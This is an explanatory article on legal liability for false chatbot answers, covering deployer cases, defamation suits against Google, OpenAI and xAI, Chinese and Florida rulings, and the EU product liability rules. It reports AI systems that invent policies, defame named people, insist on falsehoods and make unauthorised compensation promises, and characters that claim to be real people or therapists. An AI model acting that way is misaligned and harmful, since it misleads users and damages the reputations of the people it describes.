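The court in Hamm allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the legal questions were new. In June 2026, CMS listed the judgment as not final and DLA Piper described the case as still on appeal. A ruling from the Federal Court of Justice would carry much more weight with other German courts and could settle whether influence over a chatbot is enough to make its answers the deployer's own.

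### What deployers changed without a judgment

Most complaints about chatbots never reach a court. In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI programming tool, were logged out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and a bot signing as "Sam" replied that each subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy. The reply spread online, and some customers said they were cancelling. A co-founder apologised, and Cursor refunded the user and began labelling support emails written by AI. The label helps customers decide how far to trust a reply, but it doesn't make the replies more accurate.

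New York City responded differently to false answers from its MyCity chatbot, which used Microsoft's AI technology to advise businesses on local rules. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup found that it was telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. The administration kept the chatbot online, promised to improve it and strengthened the warnings beside it. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down, calling it unusable and citing its cost. In the meantime, a business could have broken the law by following the city's own advice.

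Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026) describes a smaller case from Switzerland. A father asked the chatbot of the mobile operator GoMo about roaming charges before his daughter left for a language course in France. It replied that her plan included up to three gigabytes of data. She used much less, but GoMo billed her 44 francs. It offered to cancel the charge only if she moved to a plan that cost five francs more. After a consumer programme on Swiss public radio took up the case, GoMo's parent company, Salt, found that the chatbot had confused two pieces of information and returned the money.

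In all three cases the deployer acted after publicity, and few people would sue over 44 francs. Publicity did not ensure a lasting repair. A refund corrects one bill, a label changes what customers expect, and a warning leaves them to check the answers. Within weeks of a letter from an organisation that could take it to court, Aesthetify made a repair that prevented the particular false statement. This is a reason to let consumer associations sue over chatbots, as Germany does, rather than leave each customer to recover a small loss.

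### An order for filters but not for retraining

A Chinese copyright case shows how a court can match an order to what the deployer controls. The defendant ran a website where users could generate pictures with an AI model that it had not trained and accessed through another company's service. The site produced images closely resembling Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and the company with the Chinese rights to the character sued.

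In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that the website had infringed copyright and awarded 10,000 yuan in compensation. It ordered the operator to take measures such as keyword filtering, so that ordinary prompts relating to Ultraman would no longer produce infringing pictures. The operator had already blocked some words, but users could still get such pictures by typing "Tiga", the name of an Ultraman character. The rights holder also asked for Ultraman material to be removed from the training data, but the court refused because the operator had not trained the model.

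Copying a character is a different wrong from giving a false answer, and pictures of one superhero are easier to specify than all the ways of misstating a policy. A keyword filter can also easily miss something, as the problem with Tiga shows. Aesthetify's filter could miss a description of the directors as "board-certified surgeons", and could also remove true statements about doctors who are specialists. Still, the order in Guangzhou and the repair in Recklinghausen both changed what reached the user without changing the model.

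### Can a small business answer for a model it only rents?

A shop like Tarn can reasonably object to this approach. It cannot retrain the model, inspect its training data or make it decline to answer more often when it lacks information. It may not learn that the model has changed until customers complain. Holding Tarn to the same standard as Google, which controls both the model and the product behind its search summaries, seems to make the shop liable for a weakness that only the developer can remove.

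But Tarn chose to use the model for questions about refunds. It could have shown the returns page instead, limited the bot to subjects on which it had current documents, or passed difficult questions to a member of staff. The developer knows nothing about the 60-day rule and the customer can't examine the system, so only Tarn can compare the bot's answers with its policy before anyone relies on them.

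That comparison need not be expensive for the most common questions. Tarn could have the bot answer each of its 50 most common questions 20 times and check the 1,000 answers. If the bot answered one of the questions falsely in 40% of runs, as in the agency's example, 20 runs would almost certainly expose the problem. The chance of seeing at least one false answer would fall to about 64% if the bot erred in 5% of runs, and to about 18% if it erred in 1%. Most businesses would consider this test careful, but at the 1% rate, a shop whose bot answered that question 10,000 times a year would still mislead about 100 customers.

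Testing therefore answers the complaint for frequent errors on predictable questions, such as those about the clinic's specialist titles and Tarn's returns. For rare errors, making the deployer pay needs a justification other than carelessness. The shop earns money or saves staff time by using the bot, and it can spread the cost of occasional refunds over all its sales, while the customer bears her loss alone. The shop may also be able to recover some of the money from its contractor or the developer, if their contracts allow it.

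The complaint is strongest when it is about getting the model fixed. If a thousand shops rent a model that makes up policies, judgments against them could lead each shop to add its own filter, covering only the questions it thought of. The developer might then leave the model's tendency to guess unchanged unless its customers demanded a better model or moved to a competitor. A small shop has little power to make such demands, though it is still fair to require it to honour its own returns policy.

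## When is an AI company liable for what its own chatbot says?

Google, OpenAI and xAI train their own models, build the products around them and offer them to the public under their own names. Unlike Tarn, they cannot blame a supplier for the fault. They can still argue that the words came from other people's web pages or were provoked by a user, and that nobody at the company knew the answer was false.

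Most of the cases concern defamation, which is roughly the publication of a false statement that harms someone's reputation. The injured party is usually the person or business the answer describes, not the user who asked for it. The injured party never agreed to the chatbot's terms and may never have seen its warnings.

### The publisher and another company's scam

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publishing house. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the shop's name and *Betrugsmasche* (scam), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the shop to two other companies and to subscription traps, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A search six days later produced a similar text, which added that customers received unexpected bills after phone calls.

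The publisher had no connection with either company. The first source listed in both overviews was a law firm's warning about another business, and it mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary that joined the lawsuit. One of the other companies had a similar name, which may explain the mix-up.

The publisher's lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyers resubmitted theirs through its online form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. Sometime before the judgment, the overviews changed to warn readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

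On 28 May, a regional court in Munich banned Google from repeating eight claims about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Each breach could cost Google up to €250,000.

### Why the overview counted as Google's own statement

German law distinguishes between someone who makes a harmful statement and someone who helps spread one made by another person. A court can order either to stop without finding them at fault, but a search engine that only links to other people's pages doesn't have to act until it learns of an obvious violation. Google argued that it belonged in the second group because its software automatically displayed information from third parties.

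The court disagreed, mainly because the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, including the connection with the two companies. The overview also answered the question with a "Yes", arranged the material under headings that none of the sources used, and added its own advice. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

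Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice. In 2018 that court had protected search engines from a general duty to check the pages they list, because people need search engines to use the internet and the operators usually have no contact with the pages' authors. The Munich judges replied that people can find information through the ordinary links, without an AI Overview. Google also didn't need to contact anyone to check its summary, because it could compare it with the source pages.

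The other decision was the 2013 autocomplete ruling that the clinic in Hamm also cited. It required Google to act only after learning of a possible violation. The Munich court considered that an overview goes further than autocomplete, because it answers a question instead of only suggesting one.

The judges also considered the consequences of accepting Google's argument. The publisher could not sue the law firm or the other websites, because they had never made the false claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, a victim might have nobody to sue over a false claim that took some research to detect.

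The court's argument about claims missing from the sources applies to invented and misread answers, but not to copied ones. Its argument about wording and structure could apply to almost any AI summary, including an accurate summary of a false page. The court partly accepted that consequence. Google had pointed to customer reviews with similar complaints, such as that the shop had not unlocked paid content. The court replied that Google had adopted these complaints by rewording them, and that Google had to show they were true. Unverified reviews by unknown customers were not enough.

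The court held Google responsible for the overview as its own statement, but gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than a human critic's because the opinions came from an algorithm and not from anyone's conviction. These two positions are in some tension. The court explained the difference by saying that the overviews are mainly a commercial service.

### Readers who could have checked the links

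Google also argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check a summary. The court applied a rule from press law about people who read only the front page. A newspaper is responsible for a headline that makes a complete claim, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview also made a complete claim, and nothing in its text suggested that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

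The court's view that Google could check its own summaries is technically plausible. Xu and colleagues used a language model to make the same comparison, and human reviewers almost always agreed with its verdicts. The judgment does not consider what such checks would cost across all of Google's searches. The checks would miss a falsehood that a summary had copied correctly from its source.

The judges did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had already complained twice. But they rejected the idea that Google only has to act on obvious violations.

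The order applied to Google even though the wording of the overviews had changed, because Google had not given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, to stop making the claims, and its algorithms might produce them again. This reasoning is sensible because the system's answers vary from one run to the next, so a harmless answer in April doesn't show that the January answer will never return.

Google did win on two points. The court allowed the claim that the publisher worked with a debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google and the publisher had not disproved it. Another disputed claim did not appear in either overview. The ruling is only a preliminary injunction. Xpert.Digital quotes Google as saying it planned to appeal, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* lists the order as in force.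 No appeal decision appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### Other German courts

The Regional Court of Hamburg had already taken a similar approach to xAI. Grok had posted on X that Campact, a German campaign organisation, received taxpayers' money, which Campact denied. On 23 September 2025 the court issued an interim order against xAI (case 324 O 461/25). It treated the post as xAI's own statement because the company had published it on Grok's account. Such a post is easier to attribute to the company than a search summary, which appears beside a list of other people's pages.

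Earlier the same month, a court in Frankfurt had accepted that a false AI Overview could in principle be unlawful. The court dismissed the claim because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case. A perfume company objected to Google's AI answers that named its perfumes and linked to sellers of cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the court did not regard this as Google's own use of the brands, because Google sells no perfume and each statement in the answers linked to a matching search result.

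The two rulings are compatible. Trademark liability depends on whether a company used a brand to promote its own goods or services, which is a narrower question than whether it made a statement. But the Berlin court also gave weight to how closely the answers followed their sources, so a company that keeps its summaries close to the linked pages may reduce its legal risk as well as its errors.

### How OpenAI won in Georgia

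The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group whose board he sat on. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl found within 90 minutes that the summary was false.

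Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court gave summary judgment for the company, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's three grounds at length.

First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact without trying to verify it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up and had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings. AEI, an American think tank, notes that ChatGPT had also told him it could not open his link to the document and had no information from the period of the lawsuit.

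The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would produce falsehoods. The court replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it was. Walters needed to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered no evidence of this. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", which in American law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. An expert for OpenAI testified that its efforts to reduce hallucinations led the industry, and Walters did not contest this.

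The third ground was the lack of damages. Walters admitted that he had lost nothing, and he had not asked for a retraction, which Georgia law required before he could seek punitive damages.

The ruling is weaker support for AI companies than it may seem, because each ground alone was enough to defeat the claim. A claimant with real losses could have an expert identify a specific precaution the developer left out. The Hamm court found such a precaution in the clinic's filter. For a developer, the precaution might be the check for agreement between two answers, although the company could reply that this check also lowers accuracy. Eric Goldman's blog raises another difficulty. If courts measure care by industry practice, OpenAI will nearly always meet a standard that it largely sets itself, while a smaller company may not.

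### How much protection a warning gives

Walters objected that OpenAI was behaving like a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but…", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. He argued that libel law would look very different if disclaimers were enough to avoid liability.

The comparison is fair for a general warning that appears beside every answer, true or false, because it gives the reader no particular reason to doubt the one about Walters. But Riehl also knew that ChatGPT could not open the document it was supposed to be summarising, and as a board member he could easily tell that the accusation was suspicious. A stranger looking up Walters might have had neither advantage.

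A warning also does little to protect the person the answer describes. If ten thousand people read a false accusation and most discount it because of the warning, the rest may still cancel an order with the accused person or decline to hire them. The Georgia court did not have to consider this, because the only known reader had disbelieved the answer.

Warnings may also become less effective over time. Inforrm, a media law blog, suggests that as people rely more on AI at work, courts will find it harder to say that a reasonable user would not take its answers as fact. It adds that a similar claim might still fail in England, where a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, and that is difficult if the only reader did not believe the statement.

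James Keene, an author whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, sued Google over AI Overviews that described him as serving a life sentence for murder. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google too argued that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe the overviews conveyed facts. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the judge found the two sides disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all.

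### What the Delaware court decided about Starbuck

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, first complained to Google in December 2023, after Bard, its chatbot at the time, falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged several Google accounts. A Google employee corresponded with him, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. In July and August 2025 he sent two letters to Google's legal department. His complaint lists 22 statements from the following two months, including invented convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Google does not contend that any of them are true.

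On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, denied Google's motion to dismiss. At this stage a Delaware judge has to accept the claimant's factual allegations and ask only whether the claimant could conceivably win. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Google defamed Starbuck. It also doesn't establish that an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed this for the purposes of the motion.

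Starbuck is a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence. A plaintiff suing an organisation must also "bring home" that state of mind to the people responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, these would normally be the writer and the editor. Nobody at Google wrote the sentences about Starbuck, so the responsible people might be those who designed the system, supervised its output or decided how to handle complaints.

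Google argued that its legal department was not responsible for the AI's answers. The judge could not rule out that it was, because there is little case law and managing such a tool is a team effort. This is reasonable at an early stage, because if knowledge counted only when it reached an engineer, a company could protect itself by sending every complaint to its lawyers. But the letters are not in the court's record, and nobody has yet shown which statements they identified. A letter that complained only in general terms would be poor evidence that Google knew a later accusation was false.

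The complaints about Bard raise a similar problem, because they concerned different statements from an older product. Google had combined Bard with Gemini in February 2024, and the judge did not disregard the complaints because she considered it possible that the two shared a design. The complaints are probably weak evidence about the 22 statements, since a new model can make different mistakes. But they may show that people at Google knew its chatbots were inventing damaging claims about this man, and those people would still have known this after the model changed.

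### Using the chatbot as a witness against Google

Some of Starbuck's allegations rest on the chatbot's own output. He alleges that it admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck could not reasonably call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on its word, and suggested that manipulative prompts had induced the admission of bias.

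The judge accepted both admissions for now because she could not rule out that the system tracked its users and had information about its own design. They should count for very little as evidence at trial, since the text a chatbot works from would not normally include a count of other people's conversations. The exact figure makes the claim look more reliable than it is, and may well be another hallucination. Google's records of searches and chats would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

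A defamatory statement has to reach someone other than the person it describes, so Starbuck has no case if only he received these answers. The judge relied heavily on the 2.8 million users to infer that others had seen them. Starbuck also described two people who approached him in 2025 after reading false claims from a Google AI tool, but he did not name them, and his lawyer acknowledged that identifying them could be difficult.

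The same issue limits what a provoked answer can prove. If someone asks leading questions until the chatbot produces an accusation, the transcript shows that the system can produce it, but not that ordinary users receive it. Asking neutral questions many times, as in the tests of Tarn's bot, would give a better estimate of how often they do.

Judge Adams distinguished Starbuck's case from *Walters* mainly because the Georgia court had seen evidence about the warnings and the reader. *Walters* also survived a motion to dismiss before OpenAI won, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, so Starbuck could still lose in the same way. But he alleges that he warned Google beforehand, and Delaware law doesn't require him to prove that a reader believed the statements.

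### Claimants who lost business

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, may have a stronger claim. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers had found search results falsely saying the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices.

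Wolf River alleges that none of the sources Google cited supported the claim. One newspaper article did mention Wolf River, but not as a defendant, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. The model may therefore have misread a real report. In March 2025 a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract and, according to the complaint, gave the Google results as the reason. Wolf River first put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. It will need much more evidence than one cancelled contract to prove the larger figures.

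According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Wolf River's case against Google is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of financial loss. If so, it would probably not have to show that anyone at Google knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a judge sent it back to the Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. No court appears to have ruled on the defamation claim itself.

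The musician Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. He alleges that an overview confused him with someone who has the same surname and falsely described him as a convicted sex offender, and that a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts as a result. No court is known to have tested the claim.

Keene's case is also continuing. On 14 October 2026 he filed an amended complaint, which adds overviews from as late as September. He alleges that he first complained in May 2025 and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error in its AI. If proved, an apology followed by more false statements would help a public figure who has to prove that the company knew of the problem.

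### Why the results differ

| Case | What the claimant wants | Must the company be at fault? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich publisher v. Google | An order to stop | No | Order granted; Google planned to appeal |
| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg | An order to stop | No | Interim order granted in 2025 |
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | Damages | Yes | OpenAI won in 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Damages | Yes, actual malice | Continuing |
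| Keene v. Google, Illinois | Damages | Yes, actual malice | Continuing in part |
| Wolf River v. Google, Minnesota | Damages | Yes, probably negligence | Continuing in state court |

The German and American cases differ more because of the type of remedy than because of any disagreement about AI. Suppose an AI Overview told shoppers that Tarn Outdoor was under investigation for withholding refunds, after confusing it with a Canadian company of the same name. If Tarn sought a court order to stop the claim, as the Munich publisher did, it would have to show that the overview had appeared and damaged its reputation. Google would then lose unless it showed that the claim was true. Tarn would get the order, but no money for lost sales. It could seek that money in an American court, but it would have to prove that the claim was false, that Google was negligent and that it had lost sales as a result.

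As in the Hamm case, it makes sense to order whoever controls the output to stop it, but compensation usually requires a reason to blame the company. If the Munich publisher claimed damages, a German court might also ask about fault. An American claimant may gain little from an order against a single sentence, since the model can easily rephrase it.

Warnings mattered more in Georgia than in Munich partly because the Georgia court had evidence about one well-informed journalist, while the Munich court was considering anyone who might search for the publisher.

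In both countries, it helps claimants to have told the company about a false statement. A company already knows that its model sometimes invents things, but after a complaint it may also know that a particular claim about a particular person is false. Walters had not notified OpenAI, while the Munich publisher, Starbuck and Keene all say they complained and then saw more false statements. Google objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem, but the judge found no rule requiring Starbuck to do so at this stage. In the Munich case, the overviews eventually changed to separate the two businesses, which suggests that a correction was possible there.

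### Immunity for other people's content

American internet companies have a defence that none of these rulings has tested. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It protects a social network, for example, when a user posts a libel. A company loses this protection for any information it is even partly responsible for creating.

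Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), by two lawyers at the firm White & Case, suggests that Section 230 immunity may not apply if a court treats an answer as the AI company's own product. Judge Adams's opinion in *Walters* does not mention Section 230. The defences that Bot Mutiny describes in Keene's case were that the overviews were not statements of fact and were only a starting point for research. These cases therefore do not show whether the immunity covers text that a model writes.

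Liability may depend on how the falsehood arose. Google would have a good argument against liability if an overview quoted a false sentence from a newspaper word for word, because the newspaper provided the information. The argument would be weak if the model invented the accusation. In Wolf River's case, the company's name apparently came from an article and the claim that it was a defendant came from the model, so Google would have contributed the damaging part.

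A summary that rewords a false customer review is harder to classify. The Munich court treated similar complaints as Google's own statements because Google had reformulated them. An American court could decide the opposite, because the customers supplied the accusation and Google changed only the wording.

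## How do product law, regulation and contracts divide the burden?

Walters and most of the other American claimants had to prove that an AI company was careless or worse. Product liability, the law that covers defects such as faulty brakes, removes that burden because a manufacturer must pay for the harm a defective product causes even if it took every care. Someone who relied on a false answer can use this law only if the chatbot counts as a product and the law covers that kind of harm.

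### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose Tarn sells a camping stove with a leaking valve, and the leak burns a customer. If she sues the manufacturer for negligence, she has to prove that it was careless and that this caused her burns. The manufacturer can win by showing that it tested its valves as thoroughly as any sensible company would. If she sues over a defect, she has to prove only that the stove was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused her burns.

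| | Claim based on fault | Claim based on a defect |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant proves | Carelessness, harm and the link between them | A defect, harm of a covered kind and the link between them |
| Evidence that the company took care | Can defeat the claim | Usually makes no difference |
| What matters about a chatbot | How the company trained, tested and monitored it | How safe it was |

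### The campus that did not exist

In June 2025 a man in China asked a chatbot about university admissions. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the chatbot invented a campus of a real university and kept insisting that the campus existed. When he produced evidence against this, the chatbot said it would compensate him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed his claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed.

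Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons give the fullest account in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). They worked from the court's notice because the court had not published the judgment. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes the facts slightly differently, with an incorrect campus address rather than an invented campus.

The court first held that the promise of 100,000 yuan was not binding. An AI system has no legal personality in China, so the chatbot could not bind itself. The promise did not bind the company either, because the chatbot was not its agent or messenger and there was no sign that the company had used it to announce a decision to pay. The court added that the user could not reasonably rely on such a promise from a system whose output is uncertain.

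This reasoning is convincing for an offer that no company would plausibly make. It would be less convincing if Tarn's bot promised a refund, because customers use a shop's chatbot to find out what the shop will do.

The court then decided that the chatbot was a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, explain that the court saw no concrete purpose in generative AI and no quality standard to test it against. The court also reasoned that the company could not properly foresee or control the answers, that such answers are not usually dangerous, and that strict liability would burden providers unreasonably.

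Those reasons apply to a chatbot that answers questions about everything, but much less to Tarn's bot, because it has a specific purpose and anyone can check its answers about returns against a single page.

In assessing fault, the court considered three duties. A provider must strictly review illegal content, but Chinese rules do not require it to guarantee that everything else is accurate. It must prominently tell users about the system's limits, with specific warnings for professional questions that affect people's safety or property. It must also use industry-standard technical measures, so that the system is about as reliable as others on the market. CTILS notes that the court would expect more of chatbots for health care, counselling or emotional companionship.

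The court found that the company had done enough. The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, completed the required security filings, and provided evidence of several layers of safeguards.

Under this test, as in the Georgia case, the industry largely sets its own benchmark, so a chatbot of average reliability may pass and still mislead many people.

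The user would probably have lost even under a stricter test because, according to Sixth Tone, he could not show that the false information had affected any later decision. If he had paid for a journey to the campus, the court would have had to consider a real loss.

### A Florida court separates the app from its words

American judge Anne Conway took a different approach in May 2025, when she refused to dismiss most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, including those based on product liability. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had been talking to a chatbot that played a fictional character on the company's app, Character.AI.

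The company had argued that its app was a service. The judge noted that courts do not generally treat ideas, information or words as products. According to Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, the judge therefore treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. The alleged design defects included failing to confirm users' ages and giving the characters human mannerisms.

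This distinction is hard to apply to false answers because the same conversation can be described either way. Tarn's customer could complain about the words, because the sentence about sale items was untrue, or about the design, because the bot had no step to stop it from answering when its search found nothing. A good lawyer would choose the complaint about design.

The judge did not decide whether a false statement can itself be a defect. The allegations closest to false answers were that some characters insisted they were real people and others had labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". She let these proceed under Florida's deceptive trade practices law, which, unlike product liability, directly concerns misleading people. She was not yet ready to treat the chatbot's output as speech under the First Amendment, but left that question open.

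The ruling also matters to companies that supply models. Garcia argued that Google was liable as a component maker because it had contributed technology to the model and worked closely with Character Technologies. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and the integration caused the defect. The judge accepted that Garcia had alleged enough for her case against Google to continue, but added that Google would not have been a component maker if it had merely made similar technology public.

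None of these allegations went to trial. In July 2025 the judge denied the defendants' request for an early appeal, and on 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms. The order therefore shows only that a product claim can survive a motion to dismiss.

Other claimants have adopted the theory. In May 2026 the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman prepare. In June Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Rinkerman reports that both complaints allege defective design and a failure to warn. The attorney general separately alleges fraudulent misrepresentation.

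### Europe makes software a product

The EU is due to replace its 1985 product liability rules on 9 December 2026. The replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), expressly includes software and AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or on a company's servers. A European company therefore could not use the defence that succeeded in Hangzhou.

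The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). A chatbot that launched earlier stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it. This roughly means a change that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee and that increases the danger or creates a new one. Replacing the underlying model might qualify.

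Suppose Tarn launches a new bot for customers in Germany in 2027. One of them asks whether a gas stove is safe to use inside a closed tent. The bot replies that it is, and the customer suffers carbon monoxide poisoning.

The customer might be able to sue several companies. Under the Directive, a manufacturer includes anyone who has a product designed or who presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. Tarn commissioned the bot and put its logo on the chat window, so the shop could count as a manufacturer alongside the agency that built the bot. The model's developer could be liable as the maker of a component, but only if the model itself was defective. Each liable company would owe the customer the full amount, and the companies would have to agree how to split it.

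As an exception, volunteers who publish a free, open-source model outside any business are not liable for it, but a company that builds the model into a commercial product is.

A court judges whether a product is defective by the safety the public is entitled to expect, taking into account how people will foreseeably use it. A better product is not enough to prove a defect, so the customer could not win merely by pointing to a rival model that produces fewer false answers. But a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so Tarn would lose an argument that helped OpenAI in Georgia and the provider in Hangzhou.

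### Easier proof for people without the logs

A customer can rarely rerun a conversation hundreds of times, as Tarn's agency did with the July one. The Directive reduces this disadvantage by letting a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence. It also requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, including any legal requirement to keep logs, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

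Even after disclosure, the technology may be too complex for the customer to prove the defect or its link to the harm. The court should then presume whichever he cannot prove, provided he shows that it is likely. He would not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes his case harder to prove. The company could still argue that the difficulty was not excessive and present evidence against the presumption.

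A manufacturer can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence looks weak for a model's tendency to invent answers, which is well documented, but it might be stronger for an unfamiliar fault that appears only in rare conditions.

A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise later from updates it controls. The developer of a rented model usually keeps that control, so it could not defend itself by showing that the model was safe at launch.

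### Why most false answers fall outside the Directive

These advantages apply only to certain kinds of damage. The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the defective product itself, and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. Only individuals can bring claims for their own damage.

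The poisoned camper could claim for his personal injury and the wages he lost as a result. The customer who kept an unwanted tent has lost only money, which the Directive classes as pure economic loss and excludes as a basis for a claim. She would have to rely on consumer or contract law instead, without the Directive's rules that help claimants prove their case.

Damage to reputation is not on the list either. Claims by the Munich publisher and Wolf River Electric would also fail because both are businesses. The Directive therefore would not have covered most of the false answers that have reached the courts, though they could still lead to claims under other laws.

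Even the camper faces an obstacle, because Tarn could argue that the sentence about the stove was merely information. The Directive's introduction states that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of media files or e-books. Germany's bill contained the same exclusion, according to BVMed (2026), a German association of medical technology companies.

The argument that a false answer does not make a chatbot a defective product would have some support from a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who did so had a severe skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product under the old rules, because the bad advice was separate from the printed paper that carried it.

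A chatbot produces its advice by running, unlike a newspaper, which only carries what someone has written. The Directive recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution", and keeps manufacturers liable when they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour. Treating an invented or misread answer as damage caused by the software's execution therefore seems the better reading. A bot that repeated a false safety page word for word would be much more like the newspaper. No court has yet applied the new rules to either case.

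### National laws are not all ready

The Directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that only three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament has since passed the new law, on 8 October, and that it was published on 27 October. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. People injured in countries that are late to pass their laws may have difficulty using the new rules at first, because a directive normally creates obligations between private parties only through national law.

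The Directive generally bars countries from making their rules stricter or more lenient, but some differences will remain. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defence based on scientific knowledge, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to rely on the presumptions about complex technology.

### Provider and deployer in the AI Act

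The EU's AI Act instead sets duties for companies that apply before anyone is harmed, and it gives people no right to compensation for a false answer. Most of its duties fall on either a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work.

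The Act's deployer may therefore be a different organisation from the one whose name customers see. Tarn had a chatbot built and launched it under its own name, so it could be both the provider and the deployer for customers in the EU. A shop that simply uses another company's branded bot would be only a deployer. The company that trained the underlying model has its own duties, including giving those who build on the model information about its abilities and limits. Once Tarn's contractor had been told that the model could make things up, it could hardly claim that a false answer was unexpected.

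The distinction matters most for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their deployers must arrange human oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Tarn would become a provider in this last way if it began using its returns bot to rank job applicants.

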